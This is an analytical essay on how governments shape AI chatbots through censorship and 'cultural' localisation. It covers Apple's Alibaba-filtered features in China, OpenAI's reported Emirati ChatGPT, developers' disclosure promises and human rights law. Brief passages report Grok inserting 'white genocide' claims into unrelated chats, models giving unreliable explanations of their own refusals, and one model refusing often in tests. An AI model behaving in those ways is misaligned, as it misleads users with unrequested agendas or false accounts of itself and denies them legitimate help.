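Google opened a Chinese search site, google.cn, in January 2006 and agreed to remove results that the authorities banned. When it removed results, it told users with a notice on the page. In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property and tried to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. It said it would stop censoring its results, and in March it began sending visitors to its uncensored site in Hong Kong.

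Google's share of China's search market fell from about a third at the end of 2009 to about a fifth a year later, while the Chinese search engine Baidu grew. Users gained very little, because the Great Firewall interrupted sensitive searches on Google's Hong Kong site, and by the end of 2014 the authorities were blocking nearly all of the company's services. The main benefit was that Google's staff no longer had to censor what Chinese users saw.

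In August 2018 the news site The Intercept revealed that Google was secretly building Dragonfly, a censored search app for China. More than 1,000 employees signed a letter of protest, and in July 2019 a Google executive told the US Senate that the company had ended the project.

The leading American AI developers publish lists of the countries they serve. OpenAI has long left China, Russia, Iran and North Korea off its list. In the summer of 2024 it began blocking Chinese programmers who were using its models through the API, the interface that connects a model to other software. The only reason it gave them was that it did not support their region.

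Anthropic gave fuller reasons in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies anywhere whose majority owners are in unsupported countries such as China. It argued that such companies may have to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and could use its models for military purposes or to train rival models. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the decision would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

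These reasons concern security and competition, whereas Google's reasons in 2010 included censorship. American sanctions also restrict business with Iran and North Korea, and China wouldn't let an unapproved foreign chatbot operate. So we can't infer from a developer's absence that it would refuse to censor its models.

When a company stays out, the government gets the effect of a ban without having to justify one. An Iranian student loses access to help with translating the poet Hafez as well as to criticism of the supreme leader. People who connect through a VPN risk losing their accounts, because OpenAI warns that it may suspend users in unsupported countries. Domestic developers benefit, as Baidu did in 2010. When OpenAI cut off Chinese programmers, Baidu and Alibaba quickly offered them free or cheap access to their own models.

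### Complying: Apple in China

Apple Intelligence is a set of AI features for iPhones and other Apple devices that can rewrite text, summarise email and edit photos. It first came out in the United States in October 2024, and users there can send some requests to ChatGPT. Apple couldn't do the same in China, where the authorities ban ChatGPT and require Western companies to use local models, according to heise's *Apple Intelligence in China*.

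Apple therefore turned to Chinese partners. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Plan for China Detailed in New Report* (2025), summarising Bloomberg, says that Alibaba would build software on the phone that could analyse and modify Apple's own models, and that the government could direct the filtering without the user knowing. Mark Gurman of Bloomberg called Alibaba "the censorship layer for China", in a post quoted by Neowin's *Apple Intelligence in China to get a taste of censorship, says report*. The government could also request changes through Alibaba at any time. This design resembles the security module that China's AI standard requires for chatbots on phones.

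Approval took until the autumn of 2026. In March the features briefly appeared on iPhones in mainland China by mistake. You Yunting, a Shanghai lawyer, warned that Apple could face administrative penalties, according to The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval*. In July the internet regulator added Apple's service to its list of approved providers, as Tolomia (2026) reported in *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout*. Apple then needed permits from the industry ministry to add Alibaba's models to its phones.

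Apple finally announced in October that the first features would reach users in December, and MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) still gave that schedule on 2 December.

The division of work between Apple and Alibaba may have changed since the 2025 plan. *Apple Trained Own AI Model for China Market With Help From Alibaba* (MacRumors, 2026) cites an August 2026 Reuters report that Apple had trained its own large language model for China with Alibaba's help. *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the features run on Apple's own models, and that users can also use Alibaba's Qwen, for example to ask about a photo or a PDF.

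Xinhua's *Alibaba's Qwen AI model to integrate into Apple Intelligence in landmark partnership* (2026) emphasises that users can choose whether to turn Qwen on and what to share with it. Alibaba also promised not to train its models on their requests. These measures help protect privacy, but they don't let users avoid censorship, because even with Qwen off, they are using an Apple service that the regulator had to approve.

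Apple Intelligence will offer Chinese users live translation, writing tools, photo editing and email summaries, but not Siri AI, Apple's rebuilt assistant. *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) adds that the image generator Image Playground will be missing and that the tools for generating text will be limited. These gaps have no obvious cultural reason. Most of the missing or limited features produce new text or pictures, which are harder to check in advance than edits such as removing a stranger from a photo. Apple may also have technical reasons for some of the omissions.

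Compliance has set Apple back about two years, during which Huawei and other Chinese phone makers offered AI features in China and it did not. Apple also needs the Chinese government's approval to update the models, so it can't freely improve its own product. In the United States, Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, objected to American companies "helping Chinese companies run faster". 9to5Mac, which quoted him, also expected criticism on human rights grounds because Alibaba's models censor their answers.

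Hidden filtering is the main harm to users. If an email summary leaves out a sentence about a protest, the reader has no reason to open the full message. Google's censored search site at least displayed a notice that something was missing.

Microsoft's experience shows that compliance may not last and can affect people in other countries. Its professional network, LinkedIn, launched a censored Chinese version in 2014 and announced in October 2021 that this version would close, citing a harder operating environment and greater compliance requirements. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, stayed in China. In 2022 the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that Bing did not suggest the names of some Chinese leaders and dissidents, even to users in North America. Microsoft blamed a technical error.

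### Selling cultural fit

Domestic developers can present local rules as an advantage. Peng Xiao, the head of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, said that Arabic "is not served at all by the big players in the industry", according to *UAE Company G42 Will Soon Launch Three ChatGPT Platforms*. His complaint had some basis, since most large models had been trained on far more English than Arabic text. In August 2023 a G42 company and its partners released Jais, an Arabic and English model named after the highest mountain in the United Arab Emirates.

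Some other Gulf developers emphasize religion more when they promote their models. Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, launched Humain Chat in August 2025 and advertised the chatbot's knowledge of Islamic culture and values as well as its Arabic. Qatar's Fanar has a separate system for religious questions, which looks up passages in Islamic sources before the model answers. A believer can check whether such a system quotes a verse correctly and mentions disagreements between schools of Islamic law.

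A general claim that a chatbot shares a nation's values is harder to check. *Fluent but Foreign* found that regional models do not reliably have local values, so buyers have reason to ask how a developer tested the claim. Ownership also matters. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who heads the Saudi government, chairs Humain, and a company is unlikely to let its chatbot make fun of its chairman, even if the chatbot's knowledge of Islam is excellent.

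### A ChatGPT for the Emirati government

The United Arab Emirates already had Jais and a state research institute's Falcon models when it turned to OpenAI for a specially adapted chatbot. In *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, published by the news site Semafor on 6 February, Albergotti (2026) reported that OpenAI was working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT "tuned" for the country's language, political outlook and speech restrictions. OpenAI officials told Semafor that the chatbot was for government use. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might have content restrictions.

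One unnamed person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This single account describes what the government wanted while the two sides were still settling the details, and doesn't show that OpenAI agreed. It is still the clearest example so far of a government asking for cultural and political adaptation in one product. Emiratis who dislike the monarchy may want a chatbot that understands their dialect, but they have no such reason to want one that follows the monarchy's political line.

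Commenting on the report, Amrani (2026) found it odd that the UAE was not relying on its own models, even if they were less advanced. Albergotti's explanation is that only the United States and China can build the most capable models. The UAE would therefore get a better chatbot by adapting an American one.

OpenAI would do this through post-training, since training a new model for each country would cost too much. It could teach the model Emirati forms of address without teaching it to praise Emirati foreign policy.

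The two sides also have close financial ties. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. The UAE was the first partner in OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers governments data centres and customised versions of ChatGPT.

When it launched that programme in May 2025, OpenAI (2025) described it as a way to spread "democratic AI" and offer an alternative to authoritarian versions. Its examples of democratic principles included preventing governments from using AI to amass control. Later that month, *Introducing Stargate UAE* described the Emirati partnership as "rooted in democratic values". The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies, so this description is not credible, although a company could defend doing business there in many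 other ways.

### OpenAI's rules on localisation

On the day Semafor published its report, OpenAI published *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), which explains its approach to localisation. The approach builds on the Model Spec, a public document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Some promises apply wherever anyone uses the models, and others only when OpenAI offers a product such as ChatGPT directly to consumers.

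Under the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI also encourages API developers and administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the second set of promises outside those consumer products. It does not require them to, "as it may not make sense in all cases".

| Promise | OpenAI's own consumer ChatGPT | A version run by a government or other organisation |
|---|---|---|
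| No use for severe harms, including persecution and mass surveillance | Promised | Promised |
| No use for large-scale manipulation or exclusion, or to erode participation in civic processes | Promised | Promised |
| Privacy in people's interactions with AI | Promised | Promised |
| Easy access to trustworthy information that people need for their safety | Promised | Encouraged |
| Localisation may change language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts" | Promised | Encouraged |
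| Each answer shows what OpenAI omitted for legal reasons, and what it added | Promised | Encouraged |

OpenAI made these commitments itself and decides whether it has kept them. They are still more specific than most laws on AI and culture. Anyone can check whether a ChatGPT answer includes a notice, for instance, whereas Vietnam's AI law doesn't define the cultural values it mentions.

### A question about gay rights

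Albergotti writes that, under OpenAI's plans, a user of the consumer version of ChatGPT might get a message that a request violates local law. In an example similar to Albergotti's, someone in a country that bans the promotion of gay rights might get this message after asking whether same-sex couples should be able to marry.

OpenAI's promises allow a fuller answer. ChatGPT could reply in the local language and in a formal tone, explain that the country does not recognise same-sex marriage, and describe what local clergy teach about it. If OpenAI concluded that the arguments for same-sex marriage counted as illegal promotion, ChatGPT could leave them out. It would have to tell the user what type of information was missing and that the law on promotion was the reason, but the notice would not include the arguments. If the law also required a statement of the official position, ChatGPT would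 have to mark that statement as an addition.

Under the promises, ChatGPT also could not call homosexuality an illness to please a ministry, because the World Health Organization removed it from its classification of diseases in 1990. It would have to keep information about preventing HIV easy to find, since people need that for their safety.

Even so, localisation is not supposed to change the balance of what the user reads, and an answer that gives only the arguments against same-sex marriage does change it. The Model Spec allows this through a "legal compliance" exception to its limit on localisation. The notice therefore has to make up for the missing balance, but it can only partly do so. Users who already know the omitted arguments will recognise what is missing, but a teenager who has never heard them will learn only that they exist.

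The notice would still help users distinguish culture from state control, because it would cite a law as the reason. A religious user who supports the ban and a gay user who opposes it would both know that the state, not a shared tradition, had kept the arguments out. Neither would learn this under Apple's reported 2025 plan, because the filtering would be hidden.

OpenAI may find this promise hard to keep. If a separate filter removes a paragraph, the software can add a notice automatically, but when post-training has taught the model to avoid a subject, the model has to identify what it left out. The Oversight Board's tests showed that models' explanations of their refusals can be unreliable. A government could also forbid the notice, and OpenAI would then have to break the law, break its promise or withdraw the product.

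### When the government runs the model

Suppose an Emirati civil servant asks the government's version the same question. If the government runs it as a developer or through an organisation's subscription, OpenAI encourages the notice and the factual balance but does not require them, so the government could leave out the arguments without telling the civil servant.

It could also tell the model which side to take. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that users and developers can override with explicit instructions. OpenAI argues that an explicit instruction keeps such a change visible. That works when users write the instruction themselves, but if a ministry writes it, the people who read the answers may never see it.

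The three promises that apply everywhere would remain. The promise on persecution should stop the government from using the model to find and arrest gay people. It's less clear whether making the model follow a political line would count as manipulation or as eroding participation in civic processes. A press officer who uses the model to draft a speech expects it to follow the government's position, and there is little wrong with that. But a citizen who asks how to complain about a ministry needs an honest answer, and a chatbot that insists the ministry has never made a mistake may well discourage the complaint.

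So it matters whether officials or the public use the model. Semafor reported that the model was for the government, but OpenAI for Countries also offers "customized ChatGPT to citizens". If citizens used such a version through a state app, OpenAI could treat it as its own consumer product, to which all the promises apply, or as the government's product, to which only three apply. Treating it as the government's would exclude the people who most need the notice.

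OpenAI responds that users can always get a transparent experience through its own consumer products. This is somewhat persuasive in the UAE, where Albergotti reports that the global ChatGPT will stay available, with changes where Emirati law prohibits content. But civil servants may have to use the official version at work, and a government with its own version has less to lose by blocking the global one.

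Estonia is an example of localisation in a democracy. OpenAI is working there with a foundation and the education ministry to adapt ChatGPT to the country's curriculum and teaching methods. Estonia's government also decides what children learn about history, but Estonians can criticise the result and vote the government out.

### Later deals in Abu Dhabi

OpenAI's work with Abu Dhabi had grown considerably by November 2026. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) describes agreements on government services, energy, investment and education. One is a five-year agreement with Inception42, a G42 company, to expand AI use in the UAE's government, businesses and schools. The article doesn't mention the adapted ChatGPT or its political line.

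The government project with the most public detail is quite mundane. According to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi & OpenAI Launch Machine-Readable Government Initiative* (2026), it turns written regulations into rules that an AI system can apply to routine cases, beginning with food imports. The system links each decision to the clause behind it, so an importer can look up the rule and dispute it. Officials remain responsible for the final decision. Processing takes place in Emirati data centres, and OpenAI does not train its models on the government's data.

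Food inspection is the kind of government AI use that OpenAI's supporters have in mind, and it has little to do with the monarchy's reputation. The education deal needs closer attention because a chatbot for schools will have to answer questions about the ruling families and the country's history, and a pupil is much less able than an importer to dispute an answer.

American suppliers include Microsoft as well as OpenAI. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2026) announced that it was making Microsoft 365 Copilot the standard AI tool for office work across the emirate's government, with all processing inside the UAE. Keeping data in the country can protect officials' questions from foreign governments, but not from their own.

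### Policies at other developers

Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. It lets businesses that build products on Claude restrict what the model does, but by default Claude should still tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot say why. This rule covers more products than OpenAI's promise because it also applies to what other organisations build on Anthropic's general-purpose models. But it requires less disclosure, since Claude need not tell users that a law is the reason for a restriction. The constitution does not cover some of Anthropic's specialised models. Anthropic's usage policy separately bans customers from using Claude to identify content for a government to censor.

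Openness about refusing doesn't make refusals rare, and Claude Sonnet 4, which predates this constitution, refused often in the Oversight Board's tests.

Google, Microsoft and Meta based their commitments on government demands largely on their experience with search engines and social networks. In 2008 Google and Microsoft helped found the Global Network Initiative, a group of companies, rights organisations, investors and academics. Facebook, now Meta, joined in 2013. Members promise to interpret government demands narrowly and to tell users when they have restricted content, as far as the law allows. A company could apply both promises to a chatbot with little change.

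xAI took a different step in May 2025, when it began to publish the hidden instructions it gives Grok. It did so after Grok had repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. If the published instructions are complete, outsiders can spot one that tells the model to favour a government. They can't see a preference that comes from training.

Google, Microsoft and Meta also publish counts of government requests to remove content, and OpenAI publishes counts of requests for user data. Companies would need a different way to count government requests to change a model's answers. Google's staff can record a government's request to remove a video as one request about one item, but when a regulator rejects a model and the developer retrains it, the change may affect millions of answers and the developer may never receive a written request. The Oversight Board's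 proposal that companies report government influence at every stage would cover such cases better than a total.

### Whether an adapted model is better than none

OpenAI defends adaptation by saying that most countries cannot build a leading model and want one that fits their language, laws and culture. Most people also use chatbots mainly for ordinary tasks. A nurse translating a patient's instructions benefits greatly from a good chatbot, even if it won't answer questions about the president. After Google left China, the censorship continued and a Chinese competitor gained most of the users, which strengthens the case for adaptation.

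An adapted foreign chatbot may also make censorship more visible than a local one does. If ChatGPT shows its omissions and a domestic chatbot hides them, ChatGPT's users know more about what the state is keeping from them. Albergotti adds that people under strict censorship may switch to open models they can run on their own devices, so a company that censors too much could lose them.

Critics can accept all this and still object to the Emirati version, because the global ChatGPT was already available in the UAE. The government could have had better Arabic without the political line. The argument that an adapted model is better than none is much stronger in China, where the regulator keeps unapproved chatbots out.

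The Decoder article *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* warns that even small changes to cultural narratives can have lasting effects, because generated text reaches every part of society. The experiments on chatbots and values are too short to confirm this, but in one of them deliberate instructions had a longer-lasting effect than neutral chats, and a political line is also deliberate.

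Once a company has built a version that follows one government's line, it can no longer tell the next government that this is technically impossible. It can still refuse on principle, which is easier if it has already published a limit that applies to government customers. OpenAI's notice rule could become such a limit if the company made it compulsory for any version that citizens use. Under the UN's principles for business, a company should look for risks such as setting a precedent before it signs the contract.

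OpenAI could also test the Emirati version against the global one by asking both the same questions in the same dialect. Some questions should be about wedding customs, fasting and how to address an elder, and others about the royal family's money and the country's political prisoners. Emirati readers could then judge the answers about customs, and anyone could compare the two versions' answers about the royal family and prisoners.

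## What human rights law and rights organisations say

When a government limits what a chatbot may answer, it also limits what people may ask and read. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966, sets a test for such limits. It gives everyone the right to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds", across borders and in any medium. The people who use and develop a chatbot have this right, although the chatbot itself does not.

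The covenant allows no exceptions to the right to hold an opinion, but it does allow states to restrict what people say and read. The UN Human Rights Committee, a group of 18 independent experts that monitors the treaty, explained how in *General comment No. 34* (2011). A restriction has to meet three conditions:

1. It must be in a law that people can read and that is precise enough to show them what it forbids. The law may not leave officials free to decide as they like.
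2. It must serve an aim that the covenant lists, namely the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
3. It must be necessary for that aim and proportionate to it, so the state has to choose the least intrusive measure that would work.

Protecting culture is not one of the listed aims that can justify restricting speech. A government that restricts speech to protect culture must therefore show that the rule serves a listed aim, such as protecting morals. It must also prove "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat".

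The committee has applied the third condition to a rule that really was meant to protect culture. Quebec had banned English on outdoor commercial signs to protect French, and English-speaking business owners complained. In 1993 the committee accepted that Quebec could protect French but found the ban unnecessary, since the law could have required signs in both languages. Quebec changed the law that year to allow other languages on signs as long as French was more prominent.

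General comment No. 34 also covers several kinds of rules that governments have since applied to AI. It allows criticism of every public figure, including heads of state, and opposes heavier penalties based solely on who was insulted, such as those Turkish law imposes for insulting the president. It rejects general bans on mistaken interpretations of history, such as China's ban on "historical nihilism". It says states should restrict specific content and not ban whole sites or systems, a standard the Taliban's internet cuts clearly fail to meet.

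### Whose morals count

Public morals is the permitted aim that best fits a cultural rule, and the committee has become less willing to trust governments on it. In 1982 it found no violation when Finland's state broadcaster censored programmes on homosexuality, reasoning that moral standards differ widely and that national authorities needed some discretion.

In 1993 the committee took a stricter view in *General comment No. 22* on freedom of religion. It reasoned that morals come from many social, philosophical and religious traditions, so limits that protect them must rest on "principles not deriving exclusively from a single tradition". *General comment No. 34* applied this to speech and added that such limits must respect the universality of human rights and not discriminate.

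The legal study *From ‘Margin of Discretion’ to the Principles of Universality and Non-Discrimination* (2022) points out that the committee has never made clear when a moral standard comes from enough traditions, and argues that the normal rules for interpreting treaties do not support the committee's reading. A government could reasonably complain that it can't comply with a standard this vague, just as companies complain about values clauses.

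The single-tradition rule isn't enough to decide every case either. Several religions forbid insults to what they hold sacred, so a blasphemy law can have support from more than one tradition. Yet the committee considers such laws incompatible with the covenant unless they ban only advocacy of hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. A state therefore may not order a chatbot to refuse every joke about a prophet. A developer may still decide not to offer such jokes, because the covenant binds states, not companies.

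### Which states the covenant binds

The covenant had 175 parties in March 2026, according to the NUS Centre for International Law. UNHCR's *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* lists Russia, Iran, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Turkey as parties, and China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and Malaysia as non-parties.

China signed the covenant in October 1998 but has never ratified it. Human Rights in China's *UN Treaty Bodies and China* explains that the covenant's specific provisions therefore do not bind China, but that as a signatory it must act in good faith and not defeat the treaty's purpose. When China sought a seat on the UN Human Rights Council, the UN's main political body for human rights, Human Rights Watch (2013) saw no credible reason for China to delay ratification further.

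Other treaties partly fill the gap. China has ratified the companion covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, which protects the right of everyone, including Tibetans and Uyghurs, to take part in cultural life. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have joined the Arab Charter on Human Rights, which protects free expression but requires people to exercise it in line with "the fundamental values of society". That wording gives governments much more room to restrict expression than Article 19 does.

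Enforcement is weak even against states that have joined the treaty. The committee can hear complaints from individuals only if the state has accepted a separate protocol. Russia and Turkey have accepted it, but Iran and Vietnam have not. The committee also cannot enforce its decisions.

### A general duty to respect traditional values

No state covered here has a law that requires every chatbot to respect the nation's traditional values and fines companies whose chatbots do not. Vietnam's AI law comes close, but it doesn't define the values or set a specific fine. Russia's applies its values check only to models that seek official status.

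The rule fails the first condition because a developer can't tell from the words "high moral ideals" or "a strong family" whether its chatbot is allowed to explain how to get a divorce. The list of 17 values also gives developers little guidance when the values conflict.

The values listed in Decree No. 809 only partly meet the second condition. Mercy and justice are moral ideas that many traditions share. Patriotism and service to the Fatherland are harder to defend as public morals, so the government would probably have to invoke national security and identify a specific threat. A Russian official could argue that the list satisfies the rule against basing public morals on a single tradition, because the decree credits four religions with shaping these values, although it gives Orthodox Christianity a special role.

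But a value shared by four religions can still be discriminatory. In 2009 Irina Fedotova, a Russian activist, displayed posters near a school in Ryazan, one of which read "Homosexuality is normal". A court fined her under a regional law against "propaganda of homosexuality" among minors. Russia argued that the law protected morals and children. In 2012 the Human Rights Committee found that Russia had violated her rights, because it had given no reasonable and objective grounds for banning "propaganda" of homosexuality but not of heterosexuality. The following year the Russian parliament extended the ban nationwide.

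The rule also fails the third condition. Putin has proposed a milder measure, digitising more Russian culture for developers to use. The evidence does not establish a direct and immediate threat either, since in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues the effect of a chat on people's values had almost vanished by the next task.

Russia's actual law is easier to defend than this hypothetical one, because a state that chooses software for its own offices is not restricting what citizens read at home. Subsidies for approved models are more doubtful, since the committee warns states not to use media subsidies in ways that impede free expression. If the Russian government makes approved models compulsory in schools, it will have to justify limits on what pupils can ask and learn.

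### A ban on sexual images made without consent

Suppose a law forbids making or sharing a realistic sexual image of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and requires AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent this. A developer can understand what this law forbids, because "realistic", "identifiable" and "consent" all have fairly settled meanings.

A law against faked nude pictures aims to protect the rights of others, especially the right to privacy in Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The government does not need to mention morals to justify it, so nobody has to decide whose tradition counts, and a devout woman has the same claim as an atheist.

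The ban is also necessary. A label marking the picture as fake would be milder, but it would not undo the humiliation, and victims can rarely get a picture removed once people have copied it. Annalena Baerbock, president of the UN General Assembly, said in July 2026 that 99 percent of deepfake content is reportedly sexually suggestive and that 96 percent targets women and girls, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Such percentages depend heavily on where researchers look for deepfakes, but women are clearly the main victims.

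Such a law can still restrict too much. If parliament replaces "realistic sexual image" with "indecent image", a cartoon of the president in his underwear becomes illegal. The law also needs exceptions for evidence and for victims' own reports. Even a proportionate ban can be enforced disproportionately, as when Indonesia, a party to the covenant, blocked all of Grok. Indonesia could reply that only xAI could stop Grok from making the images.

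### Russia's resolutions on traditional values

Russia took its argument about values to the Human Rights Council long before chatbots. It sponsored three resolutions there on promoting human rights through "a better understanding of traditional values of humankind":

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 26 | 15 | 6 | A workshop on the subject |
| 2011 | 24 | 14 | 7 | A study by the council's expert advisers |
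| 2012 | 25 | 15 | 7 | Examples of best practice, and more time for the study |

Russia declined to define "traditional values" when it presented the first draft, according to *UN*, a statement published by the network Women Living Under Muslim Laws. The statement warned that governments might use the term to excuse violations against women and sexual minorities.

The 2012 resolution, *Promoting human rights and fundamental freedoms*, is surprisingly mild. It repeats the Vienna Declaration's language on cultural backgrounds and on the duty of all states to protect human rights, and it stresses that nobody may invoke traditions to justify practices that violate human rights law. The values it refers to belong to "humankind in its entirety". If they do, a model trained in California could reflect them, and a state would need some other reason to keep the model out. Putin's decree ten years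 later referred instead to specifically Russian values.

Opponents of the resolution objected mainly to how governments might use the idea of traditional values. ISHR's *Council adopts resolution on traditional values without considering expert input* reports that the European Union feared misuse. Norway called for a vote and criticised Russia for not waiting for the experts' study, and Chile, Peru, Uruguay and Guatemala abstained for the same reason.

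Countries outside the West voted on both sides. Botswana, Mauritius, Mexico and Costa Rica voted against, as did the United States and the council's EU members. The majority included democracies as well as autocracies, with India, Indonesia, the Philippines and Senegal voting alongside Russia, China and Saudi Arabia.

Vladimir Kartashkin, a Russian lawyer, wrote the first draft of the *Study of the Human Rights Council Advisory Committee on promoting human rights* (2012), and the committee revised it before it came out that December. The final version states that "traditional values" has no agreed definition. It finds that some traditions support human rights and others undermine them, and that states have a duty to change harmful practices that people justify by traditional values.

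The advisers also recommended using traditional values to teach human rights, because this helps people see that human rights are not a foreign idea. In Cambodia, for example, an institute and the education ministry set out to train more than 70,000 teachers to explain human rights through Buddhist values. But the advisers insisted that traditional values can never replace international standards, because traditional values are generally subjective and unclear. Subjectivity and lack of clarity are also the main problem with values clauses in AI laws.

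The Human Rights House Foundation, which supports rights defenders, still thought the study was too soft. It told the council in March 2013 that traditional values have no legal basis, whereas human rights come from treaties, and that human rights law already protects cultural diversity.

In 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted a Russian resolution for the first time since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The resolution called on countries to celebrate the 60th anniversary of the two human rights covenants. *Russia gets resolution through UN rights council, in first since 2022* reports that 26 states voted for it and none against, while 21, mostly Western, abstained. Britain's ambassador, Eleanor Sanders, said that Russia was in flagrant breach of many of the covenants' principles. A general duty to respect Russia's traditional values would violate one of these covenants, which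 Russia again endorsed by sponsoring the resolution.

### Sovereignty and cultural diversity in AI diplomacy

China puts the argument in terms of sovereignty. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) calls on countries to respect each other's sovereignty and to "strictly abide by" local law when they supply AI abroad. It makes no exception for laws that violate human rights. Under this principle, OpenAI should help the UAE enforce its speech laws, and a Chinese company should do the same for Saudi Arabia. The text mentions neither culture nor human rights by name, though it refers to the "rights and interests of humanity" and to democracy and freedom as common values.

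The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which China's foreign ministry published in July 2025, again calls for respect for national sovereignty. It also urges countries to make their training data more diverse and to "promote, protect, and preserve the diversity of the AI ecosystem and human civilization". This means adding material, which would benefit small languages without silencing anyone. China could do this by adding more Tibetan and Uyghur writing to its own models' training data, including writing that disagrees with the government's account of those peoples.

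BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Iran and the UAE, agreed on its own AI statement in July 2025. Its leaders declared that "Digital Sovereignty and the Right to Development are Central to Global AI Governance". They supported each country's right to set its own rules "while upholding fundamental rights", a condition missing from China's initiative.

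The BRICS statement is more concrete about culture than the Chinese texts. It recognises a risk that AI will misuse or misrepresent "knowledge, heritage, and cultural values" that are poorly covered in training data. It calls for "rigorous respect to the linguistic, cultural, racial, geographical, and demographic diversity of all countries". Its remedies are international cooperation on multilingual datasets and the training of local developers. This passage does not call for control over a chatbot's answers. A separate passage on fake text and images mentions social unrest and declining trust in public institutions, and a government could use those concerns to justify censorship.

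A Ugandan or Brazilian official may support such statements to gain some say over models built abroad, without wanting to censor anyone. But the principle of sovereignty protects a government equally whether it wants models to work better in Swahili or to limit jokes about the president.

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. One of its four themes included cultural and linguistic effects, and another was human rights, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares the speakers' statements. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Turkey and Japan did not mention human rights either. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all called for AI "grounded in international human rights law".

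Japan, a democracy, also left the words out, so their absence from a short speech proves little about a government's intentions. Still, the difference makes governments unlikely to reach a binding agreement on what models may output. The speakers agreed more on wider access to AI. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the official summary listed both access and human rights protection as recurring themes. The next meeting is in New York in May 2027.

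### What rights organisations ask for

Freedom House's 2023 report on internet freedom found that laws in at least 21 countries required or encouraged platforms to use machine learning to remove political, social or religious speech that the authorities disliked. ARTICLE 19, a free-speech organisation based in London, argued in 2024 that when China promotes its network equipment abroad, it also promotes its approach to internet control. It studied Cambodia, Malaysia, Nepal and Thailand.

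Five coalitions of civil society groups responded to the Geneva meeting in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They want states to base AI laws on their existing human rights obligations, and companies to disclose what is in their training data. They also want tests of a model's trustworthiness to follow human rights law instead of the companies' own measures. The coalitions demand "zero tolerance" of intimate deepfakes, so they do not oppose every limit on what AI can produce.

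They also share much of the concern about culture. The report notes that the 2.2 billion people still offline are largely absent from the data developers use. It recommends that governments support data that these communities consent to provide and control themselves, much as Te Hiku Media does with Māori recordings.

The coalitions are less specific about state censorship of chatbots. Their examples of AI uses that governments should ban or suspend include mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and "manipulative or deceptive design practices". The list is only illustrative, and it doesn't name political control of a model's answers, but a hidden filter that removes news of a protest from an email summary might count as deceptive design.

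The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are the main standard for companies. The Human Rights Council endorsed them by consensus in June 2011, and Russia was one of the sponsors. Under these non-binding principles, states must protect people from abuse by companies, companies must respect human rights wherever they operate, and victims must have access to a remedy.

The principles ask companies to carry out human rights due diligence, which means finding, preventing and reporting the harm that their products do to people's rights. For a chatbot adapted to a government's wishes, this would involve at least four steps:

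1. Before signing the contract, the company asks who could suffer, and consults people such as local journalists, religious minorities and gay users.
2. It changes the product or the contract to reduce the harm, for example by requiring a notice whenever the model leaves something out because of a law.
3. After launch, it tests whether the changes work, in the languages that people actually use.
4. It publishes what it found and gives users a way to complain.

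If local law forbids any of these steps, the principles say a company should obey the law but look for ways to honour human rights as far as it can. If it has no influence over the harm, it should consider leaving, taking into account how that would affect people's rights. The principles give Apple no simple answer about China, but they suggest that it should tell Chinese users about the filtering or explain publicly why it can't.

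Due diligence works best while engineers are still designing the product. In July 2026 the UN human rights office's technology project and BSR, a business consultancy, began working together to build due diligence into the design of AI products, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). The Oversight Board's recommendations to AI companies are compatible with this approach.

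### What campaigns have achieved

Campaigns have had more success with companies than with authoritarian governments. In 2018 more than 60 rights groups joined Google employees in opposing Dragonfly, the censored search app for China, and Google dropped it. We can't tell how much the groups contributed, because employees and members of the US Congress were also criticising the project at the time.

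A campaign over Apple's removal of apps in China led the company to publish a human rights policy in 2020. In February of that year, about 40 percent of the votes at Apple's annual meeting went to a proposal that the company report on its policies on free expression. Apple opposed the proposal, and it failed. The human rights policy, published later that year, refers to the UN Guiding Principles. Apple still accepted the filtering that Bloomberg reported in 2025.

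In Russia, business groups and the president's legal council did most to get the draft AI law cut back. Foreign rights groups had little chance to influence the draft. The authorities declared Freedom House an "undesirable" organisation in 2024 and Amnesty International in 2025, and Russians who take part in such an organisation's work risk prosecution.

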